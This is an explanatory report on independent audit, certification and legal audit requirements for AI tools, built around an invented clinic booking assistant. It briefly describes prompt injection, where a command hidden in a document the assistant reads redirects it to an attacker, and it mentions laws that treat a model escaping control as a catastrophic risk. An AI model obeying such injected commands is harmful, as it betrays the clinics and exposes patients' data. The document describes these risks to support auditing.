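# Independent audit, certification and monitoring of AI tools for security, privacy and transparency

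## What an independent audit of an AI tool involves

In an independent audit of an AI tool, an outside body checks whether the tool and the organisation behind it meet stated criteria. The criteria can come from a law, a technical standard, a contract or the company's own published promises. The auditor reads documents, interviews staff, inspects records and tests the tool, then compares the evidence with the criteria and reports a conclusion for others to use. These audits commonly cover security, privacy and transparency, and they draw on methods long used in financial auditing and consumer product testing.

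### An example: the clinic assistant

The clinic assistant is an invented example of an AI tool. Patients write to it to book appointments and ask about bills, and it handles 40,000 conversations a day. The software company that makes the tool and sells it to a group of clinics is its provider, and the clinics, which use it in their work, are its deployer.

The provider rents its language model from a larger AI developer and sends each conversation to that developer to get a reply. It has added standing instructions for the model, a connection to the clinics' patient records, a function that sends messages, and logs stored on a cloud company's servers. Names, phone numbers, diagnoses, insurance details and unpaid balances therefore pass through the systems of at least four organisations.

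An attacker could hide a command in a document that the assistant reads, making it follow the attacker's instructions instead of the clinic's (prompt injection). Even without an attacker, the assistant could confuse two patients with the same name and send one of them the other's bill, or wrongly tell someone that their insurance covers a procedure. A thief could copy the logs. The model developer could release a new version of the model, after which the assistant starts to discuss things it previously refused to discuss.

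### Who checks, and what an outsider adds

Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets requirements. ISO/IEC (2020), the two international standards bodies, defined its vocabulary in standard 17000. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment*, the British standards body's notice of the same standard, distinguishes assessment by a first, second or third party. The provider makes a first-party check when it tests its own clinic assistant. The clinics make a second-party check when they send the provider a security questionnaire before signing, because they are the buyer. A third party is neither the maker nor the buyer of the tool.

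The provider's engineers know the tool best, but they are under pressure to launch it on time. The clinics have good reason to want a safe tool but little means of examining how one works. Larger and richer buyers have the same difficulty. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results of a survey of 196 UK financial firms, which the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. Bought-in AI made up 39% of the firms' systems and 53% of the systems they rated highly material. About 34% of respondents said limited transparency into outside systems was a major constraint on using them.

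A third party can combine independence with inside access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for audits of the most advanced AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that a company's own statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outside critics are credible but often see too little to judge the risk. They propose an outside auditor with deep, secure access to non-public information. Internal checks fall short, they argue, because close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts and managers who want to ship a product can press safety staff to narrow a test or sign off early. An auditor who works with several companies can also compare them and bring good safeguards from one to another.

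There is some evidence that outsiders find real faults. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit those tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. Brundage and colleagues add that developers fixed problems found by the institute and its US counterpart. This evidence comes only from developers that chose to open their models, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to compel access. It also comes from testing, which is only one part of an audit, and nobody knows how many of these faults the developers' own staff would have caught a little later.

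The people who rely on an audit want different things from it:

- Buyers save effort. A clinic group can read one competent report where it would otherwise have to investigate the tool itself, and if a patient later sues, the report is some evidence that the clinics took reasonable care.
- Patients and other users will rarely read the report. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned focus groups with 35 members of the public for DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), and the participants judged technology by shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a certification mark.
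- Insurers need data on how often a tool fails and how badly. Without it, some of them exclude AI-related harm from their policies altogether.
- Regulators gain evidence that they lack the staff to collect, and in some fields the law requires the audit.

The case for these benefits rests mostly on analogies with other industries. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to make insurance easier to get and purchases quicker, but they have no measurements from AI to support this, and several of them work for organisations that test or insure AI systems. They also concede that if only some companies submit to audits, careless companies that skip them undercut the careful ones that pay for them.

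The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The group's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' practices much. For the clinics, an audit's criteria therefore matter more than the fact that one took place.

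### From a test to a certificate

An evaluation tests how a model or tool behaves. A tester might send the clinic assistant a thousand hostile messages and count how many replies disclose another patient's data. Verification is narrower and checks whether one specific claim is true, such as the provider's claim that it deletes its logs after 30 days. An audit can include both, but the auditor also checks what the company does with the results, who can change the assistant's instructions, and whether anyone fixed the fault after the last failed test and kept a record of it. Where the company misses a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity, usually graded major or minor.

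The confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, which auditors call the assurance level, depends on the auditor's access and testing. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for advanced AI developers. At the lowest, the auditor still takes much of the company's information on trust, while at the highest the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

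Certification makes a good audit result public. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), written by specialists from universities, companies and non-profits, describes a process in which an independent body attests that an organisation, or its staff, systems or products, meets specified requirements, typically with a mark or label. A certificate covers a stated scope and period. Many audits don't lead to a certificate and end with a private report to the company that paid for them.

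The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes accreditation as an assessment of whether an organisation can certify, test or inspect competently, impartially and consistently. The accreditor examines the certification body and does not certify the AI tool.

For the clinic assistant, the whole chain would run like this:

1. An accreditation body examines a certification body, looking at its auditors' skills, its impartiality and its procedures for one particular kind of certificate. In the UK the accreditor is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). The United States has the ANSI National Accreditation Board, and Canada the Standards Council of Canada.
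2. The certification body audits the provider, which is now the auditee, against a published standard. If the provider meets the requirements, the certification body issues a certificate.
3. The provider shows the certificate to the clinics.
4. The clinics check that it covers the assistant they are buying, and that the body which issued it holds accreditation for that kind of work.
5. Patients, and perhaps the clinics' insurer, rely on the clinics to have done so.

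Each person in this chain relies on work they did not see, and a gap at any step affects the patient. The provider might hold a genuine certificate for how it runs its offices, which a hurried buyer might mistake for certification of the assistant. Or the certification body might be accredited only for other kinds of work.

In AI, the upper part of the chain is new. When the UK government published its roadmap in September 2025, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems, which cover how an organisation runs its AI work rather than how a product performs. Certifications of individual competence in AI assurance existed, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them.

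The criteria are also unsettled. The Certification Working Group found that early AI standards described how a company should make and carry out decisions, but not what those decisions should achieve, such as safety, efficiency or profit. It wants governments to decide those goals. Until they do, two companies with similar certificates can be pursuing different goals.

### Security, privacy and transparency

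In an audit, security means the ability of the tool and the systems around it to withstand deliberate misuse. An auditor of the clinic assistant would ask whether anyone could get it to send them another patient's record by writing the right words.

Privacy concerns what happens to personal data even when nobody attacks the system. The auditor checks what data the companies collect, why they use it, who receives it and how long they keep it. A typical question is which of the four organisations hold a copy of what a patient wrote, and when each deletes it.

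Transparency means people can find out what they need to know about the tool. Patients should know that a machine is answering them, and the clinics should know the assistant's limits. The auditor might ask whether the clinics could work out why the assistant sent a particular message a month earlier.

These aims can conflict, most plainly over logs. If the provider stores the full text of every conversation, along with each record the assistant opened and each message it sent, its security staff can trace an attack and the clinics can explain a mistake. But at 40,000 conversations a day, the provider also accumulates more than 14 million conversations a year about people's health and money. Deleting everything after a week protects the patients but destroys the evidence of any attack noticed later. The provider can compromise, for example by keeping a list of the assistant's actions for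 longer than the text of the conversations, but every compromise gives something up. Somebody has to consider security and privacy together, because an auditor hired to look only at security may well recommend more logging, one hired for privacy may recommend less, and each would be right by their own criteria.

Openness can also help attackers, so AI developers hold back some details of their safeguards. The UK government found that companies often refuse auditors the information they need, but they can also share more than the audit requires and expose their systems or their customers' data. One remedy is a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that gives the auditor access without handing over the data. The AI Security Institute has piloted enclaves for AI evaluation with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

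### Why AI tools strain ordinary audit methods

Conventional software mostly gives the same output for the same input, so a tester who has checked a function once can expect it to work the next time. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same question can get a correct answer one time and a wrong one the next. Patients also phrase their questions in many different ways.

Suppose the clinic assistant discloses another patient's data in one conversation out of 10,000. At 40,000 conversations a day, that is about four disclosures a day. An auditor who runs 1,000 test conversations has about a 90% chance (0.9999 to the power of 1,000) of seeing no disclosures. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs about 30,000 conversations, assuming the test conversations resemble real ones. Attackers do not behave like average patients, so auditors also have to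 search for weak points deliberately.

The clinic assistant runs on a model that belongs to another company. The assistant's provider may promise that no patient's words will ever train a model, but only the model developer knows for certain. The auditor can read the contract between the two companies but usually has no right to inspect the developer's systems. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a company that builds on another's model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. Their scheme covers developers of advanced models but not companies that only build on them, such as the clinic assistant's provider. The Certification Working Group met the same problem in 2024, when auditors had no settled guidance on which company in a layered chain of suppliers had to answer for which claim. A report on the clinic assistant should therefore list what the auditor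 took on trust from the model developer.

The tool also keeps changing after the audit. The developer updates the model, the provider rewrites the instructions, and patients find new uses for the assistant. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse when an assumption fails. Some findings last longer than others. A finding that two named managers must approve every change to the assistant may hold for a year, while a count of how many hostile messages got through may be out of date after the next model update.

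### The size of the audit market

The best official figures come from the UK, and they cover more than independent audit. DSIT counted 524 firms that sold AI assurance, meaning services and tools for measuring and communicating whether AI systems deserve trust. The firms employed about 12,600 people and generated an estimated £1.01 billion in gross value added, a measure of their contribution to the economy. Only 84 of them specialised in assurance, and these accounted for £0.36 billion of the value added. The rest were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that mainly use AI themselves. Much of what the 524 firms sold was advice, training and software, so the market for independent audits is smaller than these totals by an unknown amount. For comparison, the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the value added of the country's whole AI sector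 at £11.8 billion.

Forecasts for the AI assurance market vary widely. In November 2024 DSIT expected it to reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent rate. Ten months later the UK government's roadmap gave £18.8 billion for the same year, on the condition that barriers to AI adoption come down. The higher number is better read as an ambition. The 2024 estimate of the market's current size has not been revised, and the trade association techUK was still quoting it in June 2026 in *DSIT’s AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*. techUK also noted that people who assure AI systems have no agreed skills framework and no professional body to uphold standards. That month the government launched a consortium on AI assurance with BCS, the professional institute for IT, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). The consortium's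 tasks under the roadmap include a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who do this work.

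## Which audits the law requires

Few laws make a company hire an outside body to audit its AI. More of them order the company to assess itself, and some schemes that news reports have described as audit rules are voluntary. This is how the main ones stood in December 2026:

| Rule | Who does the checking | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Mandatory outside audit** | | | |
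| EU AI Act: some biometric systems, and AI in products such as medical devices | Notified body | 2 December 2027 (biometrics), 2 August 2028 (products) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315: largest AI developers | Independent auditor, every year | 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| New York City Local Law 144: hiring tools | Independent auditor, every year | Enforced since July 2023 | $500, then $1,500 per violation |
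| **Mandatory, but the company's own staff may do it** | | | |
| EU AI Act: most other high-risk systems | Provider | 2 December 2027 | As above |
| California privacy regulations: cybersecurity | Internal or outside auditor, every year | First reports due 2028 to 2030 | About $2,700 per violation, $8,000 if intentional |
| China: personal-information audits | Company or outside firm; a regulator can insist on an outside firm | 1 May 2025 | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |
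| **Voluntary** | | | |
| California SB 813 | State-designated verification organisation | Designation scheme due by 2028 | None for going without an audit |
| White House accord | External auditor or evaluator | Signed 29 September 2026 | None |

### European Union: notified body or self-assessment

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I lists existing product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. AI covered by one of these laws is high-risk if it is a product or a product's safety component, and if the law already requires a third-party assessment of that product.

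The requirements are much the same in both cases. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, give deployers usable instructions, allow for human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Who confirms this depends on the type of system:

- **Most Annex III systems.** The provider assesses itself. It checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and its monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. No outsider looks at the system unless an authority later asks to. A tool that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers can go on sale this way.
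- **Biometric systems**, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions. The provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (European standards that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose) or common specifications that the European Commission has issued in their place. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, which examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation. Where police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.
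- **AI in regulated products.** The provider follows the procedure in the product law, and the assessor adds the AI Act's requirements to the usual checks. For most medical software that means a notified body.

The provider also decides whether its system is high-risk in the first place. An Annex III system doesn't count as high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural task or otherwise poses no significant risk. The provider has to document that judgement but doesn't need anyone's approval. The Act therefore requires far fewer outside audits than people tend to think.

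The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, reports that the EU published the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 24 July 2026. It came into force three days later, less than a week before the original deadline for Annex III systems. Those systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator, gives the same two dates. A system already on the market when its date arrives comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid major changes. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

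The amendment delays only some of the Act's requirements, and the National Law Review warns companies against treating it as a broad pause. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, for example, must already test them for systemic risks, meaning society-wide dangers. The Act lets developers do this testing themselves, but those who sign a voluntary code of practice commit to bringing in independent evaluators in many cases.

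### Illinois: a yearly audit for the largest developers

Illinois passed the first US law that requires an outside audit of advanced AI developers. According to LegiScan's record of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), the state Senate approved it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The audit duty applies only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. The audit clause sets no deadline for completing the audit.

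From 2028 each large developer must also publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, how it responds, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the framework and met the related duties, such as publishing a transparency report with each new model. The Act limits this compliance audit to its section on frameworks and reports. The duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general.

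The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- the names of the people who did the audit, and any conflicts of interest
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
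- the lead auditor's signature

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

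Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which apply to a developer that skips the audit, doesn't publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its risks or fails to follow its own framework. The $3 million maximum for a repeat violation is 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the audit duty covers, and trivial for the leading developers. The published report may put more pressure on them than the fine.

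The law has a more serious gap in its criteria, because each developer writes its own framework and chooses its own danger thresholds. The auditor reports on whether the company did what it promised, so a company with lax thresholds could pass. The framework also concerns only catastrophic risk, which the Act limits to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The incident must also involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. This definition excludes ordinary leaks of personal data.

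California and New York have similar laws for the same group of developers, but neither state requires an audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), both require a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The developer decides how much third-party assessment to use.

### California and Virginia: building a system of auditors

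In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two further laws on AI audits, described in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems and models, with a plan for designating them due by 2028. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, due by 2029.

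The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading, because SB 813 does not require any company to have an audit. It lets companies that want one find a state-recognized assessor, and it may matter more later if another law, an insurer or a large customer starts to require such an assessor.

A developer might also volunteer for an audit, hoping that a good result would protect it in court. As introduced in 2025, the bill offered developers of certified models a defence against some claims for personal injury and property damage. Critics saw this as a way for companies to buy immunity. The wording that Newsom signed may differ, so a developer would need to check it before relying on that defence. In an ordinary negligence case, a good audit report helps, but the other side can attack the audit's scope or point out that the tool has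 changed since it was audited.

Virginia has gone less far. Its HB 797 orders a study and places no audit duty on companies.

### Federal level: promises without penalties

The US government has no general requirement for outside audits of AI. A White House executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to establish a voluntary framework for working with developers of advanced models (Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). Officials then drafted a process for vetting these models before release. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the White House did not plan to publish the process, so only participating companies would know which criteria the models had to meet.

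A public commitment followed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, including whether they break into other systems.
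2. An internal team that checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the faults.
3. Independent outside assessments of the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone involved.

The accord's text, as printed in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), commits each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Because an evaluator is enough, a company could comply with an outside test of one control and never have a full audit. The reported terms set no deadline, don't define independence, don't require companies to publish results and include no penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

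The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Congress has not made reviews mandatory. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists federal legislation among the proposals for outside assessment. One bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a government testing programme before release, and would fine developers that do not comply at least $1 million a day. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It will lapse unless Congress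 passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

A federal law could also replace the Illinois audit. SB 315 lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard instead, if the state has designated that standard as equivalent and the standard requires both incident reports and independent audits. The accord would probably not qualify, because its reported terms include no incident-reporting rules.

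### Rules for hiring tools and personal data

Older and less prominent rules cover many more companies than the frontier laws do, because they apply based on what a tool is used for or whose data it handles.

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the year before it is used. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

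The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a poor result once it has published the result. The law applies only where the tool's output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or is used to overrule a human's conclusion, so an employer can avoid the audit by treating the score as one of several equally weighted factors. The audit does not test security or privacy.

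California's privacy regulations require a yearly cybersecurity audit from businesses that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. They also require one from businesses with more than about $26.6 million in annual revenue that handle the personal information of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive information of at least 50,000 consumers. The audit covers areas such as passwords and other login checks, encryption, access rights, software updates, staff training and the supervision of suppliers. Businesses with more than $100 million in revenue must finish their first report by 1 April 2028, those with $50 million to $100 million by 1 April 2029, and smaller ones by 1 April 2030.

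An employee may carry out this audit if the business keeps them independent of the work under review, so the table groups the audit with self-assessment. An executive certifies to the state's privacy agency that the business has completed the audit, but the business does not file the audit report. The same regulations require the business to do a separate risk assessment for activities such as processing sensitive data or using automated tools for important decisions about people.

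China's audit rules cover any organisation that handles personal information, whether or not it uses AI. Organisations that hold data on more than 10 million people must audit their compliance at least every two years, and others must do so at reasonable intervals they choose themselves. The auditor checks, among other things, whether the organisation has a legal basis for collecting the data, has told people about it, protects sensitive information, and meets the rules on automated decisions and transfers abroad. Most organisations may use their own staff, but the regulator can order an outside audit if it finds serious risks or if an incident exposes the data of more than a million people or the sensitive data of more than 100,000.

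### Which rules reach the clinic assistant

No rule described here would routinely require an outside audit of the clinic assistant. Which duties apply depends on where the clinics are.

In the EU, Annex III does not list booking and billing as high-risk uses. Since August 2026, the assistant must still make clear to patients that they are dealing with a machine. The provider must also mark the assistant's text as artificially generated in a form that software can detect. AKOS gives 2 December 2026 as the marking deadline for systems on sale before August. Under the EU's general data protection law, the clinics would have to assess the privacy risks of handling health data on this scale, and they may do this assessment themselves.

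A new feature could change the result. If the provider let the assistant ask about symptoms and advise patients on treatment, the software could count as a medical device. Most such software needs a notified body's approval under the medical device rules that already apply, and from August 2028 that assessment would also cover the AI Act's requirements. An assistant that sorted emergency patients by urgency would also come under Annex III. A sales team might see either change as minor, so the provider needs someone to check the legal category before each new feature goes live.

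In the United States, the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, requires the clinics to analyse the security risks to patient records. The provider, the model developer and the cloud company have the same duty when they handle those records on the clinics' behalf. None of them has to hire an outsider to do the analysis. California's cybersecurity audit would mainly concern other data, such as records of visitors to the clinics' websites. A group of clinics can easily hold sensitive data on more than 50,000 people, which is a threshold for the audit, but the state's privacy law exempts most patient information that HIPAA or California's own medical privacy law already protects. New York City's law would apply only if the clinics used an automated tool to choose staff.

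Illinois SB 315 does not apply to the provider, because it rents its model and has not trained one. The law may well apply to the model's developer. If it does, from 2028 the clinics could read the published summary of the developer's audit and learn whether the developer follows its own rules on catastrophic risk. They would learn almost nothing about whether the assistant might send a patient someone else's bill.

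If the clinics were in China, they would have to audit their handling of personal information periodically, and their own staff could do the audits. A theft of the logs might lead to an outside audit. At 40,000 conversations a day, the logs would hold health data on 100,000 people after ten days, even if each patient had four conversations.

Most clinics that want an independent audit of the assistant will therefore have to ask for one in their contract with the provider. They can then set criteria that fit their own risks, such as the disclosure of one patient's records to another.

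## Choosing a competent and independent auditor

In most places nobody needs a licence to sell an AI audit. If the clinics write an audit into their contract with the provider, they have to judge for themselves whether a candidate can do the work and can afford to report what it finds. They can make six checks, in this order:

1. **Technical skill.** The clinics should ask who exactly will do the testing and what those people have tested before. At least one of them should have attacked a language-model tool that can read records and send messages, because a tester used to ordinary websites may look only for weak passwords and outdated servers. A question about sample size is also revealing. A candidate who offers 100 test conversations to rule out a fault that occurs once in 10,000 doesn't understand the problem.
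2. **Audit skill.** A good attacker can still be a poor auditor. Auditors have to pick their own sample of records instead of accepting the company's, trace a manager's claim back to the logs, grade nonconformities consistently, and keep notes that would let someone else repeat the work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, observes that technical testers understand how models behave, while assurance professionals know governance and internal controls, and that neither background qualifies a person for everything. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, but the point holds, and most buyers will need a mixed team.
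3. **Accreditation.** The clinics should look the candidate up in the accreditation body's own register and check that the entry covers this kind of work. A letter from the candidate proves little. For newer work, such as testing for prompt injection, they may find no accredited candidate, and should then ask who outside the audit team reviews its reports.
4. **Other business with the auditee.** Both sides should list their dealings over the past few years, including consultancy, software sales, investments, referral commissions and staff who moved from one to the other. Desai's example is a firm that helped to design the safeguards it now has to judge.
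5. **Who pays.** The clinics need to know who chose the auditor, whether any of the fee depends on the result, and how much of the auditor's income comes from this one client.
6. **Freedom to report bad findings.** The contract settles this. It should let the auditor send the report to the clinics and the provider at the same time, record any refusal of access, and keep a finding that the provider disputes. The provider may correct factual errors in a draft but should have no power to rewrite or bury it. A candidate who has never failed a client or held back a certificate needs to explain why.

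### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

An accreditation body does much of this vetting for audits that certify AI management systems against the standard ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC (2025) published standard 42006 for the bodies that carry out these audits. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets rules for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) DOCUMENTATION REVIEW REPORT*, a checklist from India's national accreditor, lists the requirements of both 42006 and 17021-1.

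The general rules already forbid a certification body from selling management system consultancy or running a client's internal audits. If it has run a client's internal audits in the past, the recognised safeguard is to wait at least two years before certifying that client. The same two-year gap applies to a person who has advised the client, and to a client that took advice from a company related to the certification body. A certification body may not suggest that certification will be easier, faster or cheaper if a client uses a particular consultant.

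ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI:

- **Consultancy.** The certification body may not advise its AI certification clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It could not, for example, act as the provider's external data protection officer and also certify its AI management.
- **Disguised advice.** It may not recommend specific solutions, and it may not get around the ban on internal audits by calling them inspections or assessments. It may teach public courses, check whether a client is ready for an audit, and point out a weakness without prescribing the remedy.
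- **Experience.** Each auditor needs a university-level education, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, 24 hours of training and recent practice in auditing management systems.
- **Team leaders.** A leader must have taken part in every stage of at least three management system audits, and must have worked under someone experienced in AI audits. During a transition period that ends by the close of 2027, information security audits can stand in for AI ones, because so few people have done the latter.
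- **Outsourcing.** The certification body may not pass AI certification work to another organisation, although it may contract individual outside auditors.
- **Insurance.** Its cover must be in proportion to its clients' turnover. The cover is for harm from failures in how an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001, and the standard distinguishes this from product liability.

The team as a whole must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. If the clinic assistant sent a patient's diagnosis to a stranger, the auditors would need to work out whether the cause was a missing test, an unapproved change or a manager who ignored a warning.

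These rules are strict about advice but require fairly little expertise in AI. One year of AI-related work could mean a year of managing a chatbot project, and the standard does not require an auditor to have broken into one. That experience may be enough to audit a management system, but it would not qualify anyone to test the assistant. The auditee also still chooses and pays the certification body. The general rules require the body to show that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, but they do not limit how much of its income may come from a single client.

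### The independence clauses in Illinois and California

Three US state laws from 2026 set rules for AI auditors. Illinois SB 315 covers compulsory audits of the largest developers. California SB 813 covers auditors that want the state to designate them as independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 covers auditors on the state's future register.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
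| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Fees from the auditee** | Allowed, but payment may not depend on the result | Allowed at reasonable market rates, but neither payment nor its amount may depend on the result | Covered by the general rule on financial interests |
| **Ties to the auditee** | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No operational or management dependence, and no control by the auditee over conclusions | No interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair independence |
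| **Skill** | Must have employed or contracted experts in the safety of frontier models | Must have staff with sufficient technical expertise | Must register and supply specified information |
| **Disclosure** | Conflicts of interest, and how the auditor manages them, go in the audit report | Changes in funding and governance go in a yearly report to the state | The state publishes information about each auditor |

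Illinois has the plainest rule, which excludes any auditor that owns shares in a developer. The summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins is less clear about whether a large consultancy contract would also count as a financial interest. The state may also struggle to spot a lenient auditor. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, so officials who read a report with little criticism might not be able to tell whether the company was careful or the auditor was lenient.

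A state agency still has to turn SB 813's clauses into a working scheme. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a legislative tracker's copy of the final text, lists grounds on which the agency must consider suspending or removing an auditor, including conflicts of interest, false statements in an application or report, poor record-keeping and lapses in the auditor's own cybersecurity. The threat of removal could matter more than the wording on fees if the agency has the staff to act on it.

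AB 1405 has the broadest rule on relationships. It also forbids a registered auditor to seek, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee while taking part in the audit. The official digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that earlier drafts would have barred auditors from working for the auditee for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the 12 months before it. Under the final law, an auditor can start discussing a job with the company as soon as the audit ends, unless the general rule on relationships prohibits it.

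Licensed accountants and accounting firms that meet certain conditions can be exempt from AB 1405's independence standards and some of its reporting duties. They already answer to the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate when the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law. Accountancy has older and more detailed independence rules than AI testing. But two people doing the same AI audit could work under different rules, and a board that licenses accountants may struggle to judge whether a language model was tested well.

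All three laws let the company under audit choose its auditor.

### How an auditor ends up serving the auditee

An auditor, standard-setter or regulator is captured when it serves those it is meant to check. Capture rarely requires a bribe. An auditor who wants next year's contract can become captured by giving the client the benefit of the doubt whenever a judgement is close.

Future fees can give an auditor a strong financial reason to write a false report when the chance of exposure is small. As a rough example, suppose an auditor earns £40,000 a year from a client and hopes to keep it for another five years. An unfavourable report puts £200,000 at risk. If a false report has a 2% chance of being exposed, exposure would have to cost the auditor more than £10 million before honesty became the better financial choice. Most auditors also have a conscience and a reputation to protect.

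The auditee can also shop around, asking several firms how strictly they would read a requirement or how narrow a scope they would accept, and then hiring the most lenient. This works without any firm lying. Strict firms lose business, and after a few years the market has fewer of them.

An auditor has more to lose by displeasing a client that also buys consultancy from it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then banned accounting firms from selling most kinds of consultancy to listed companies they audit. AI auditors may be tempted to sell a client a "readiness" package and then certify the result. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids this, but an unaccredited firm is free to do it.

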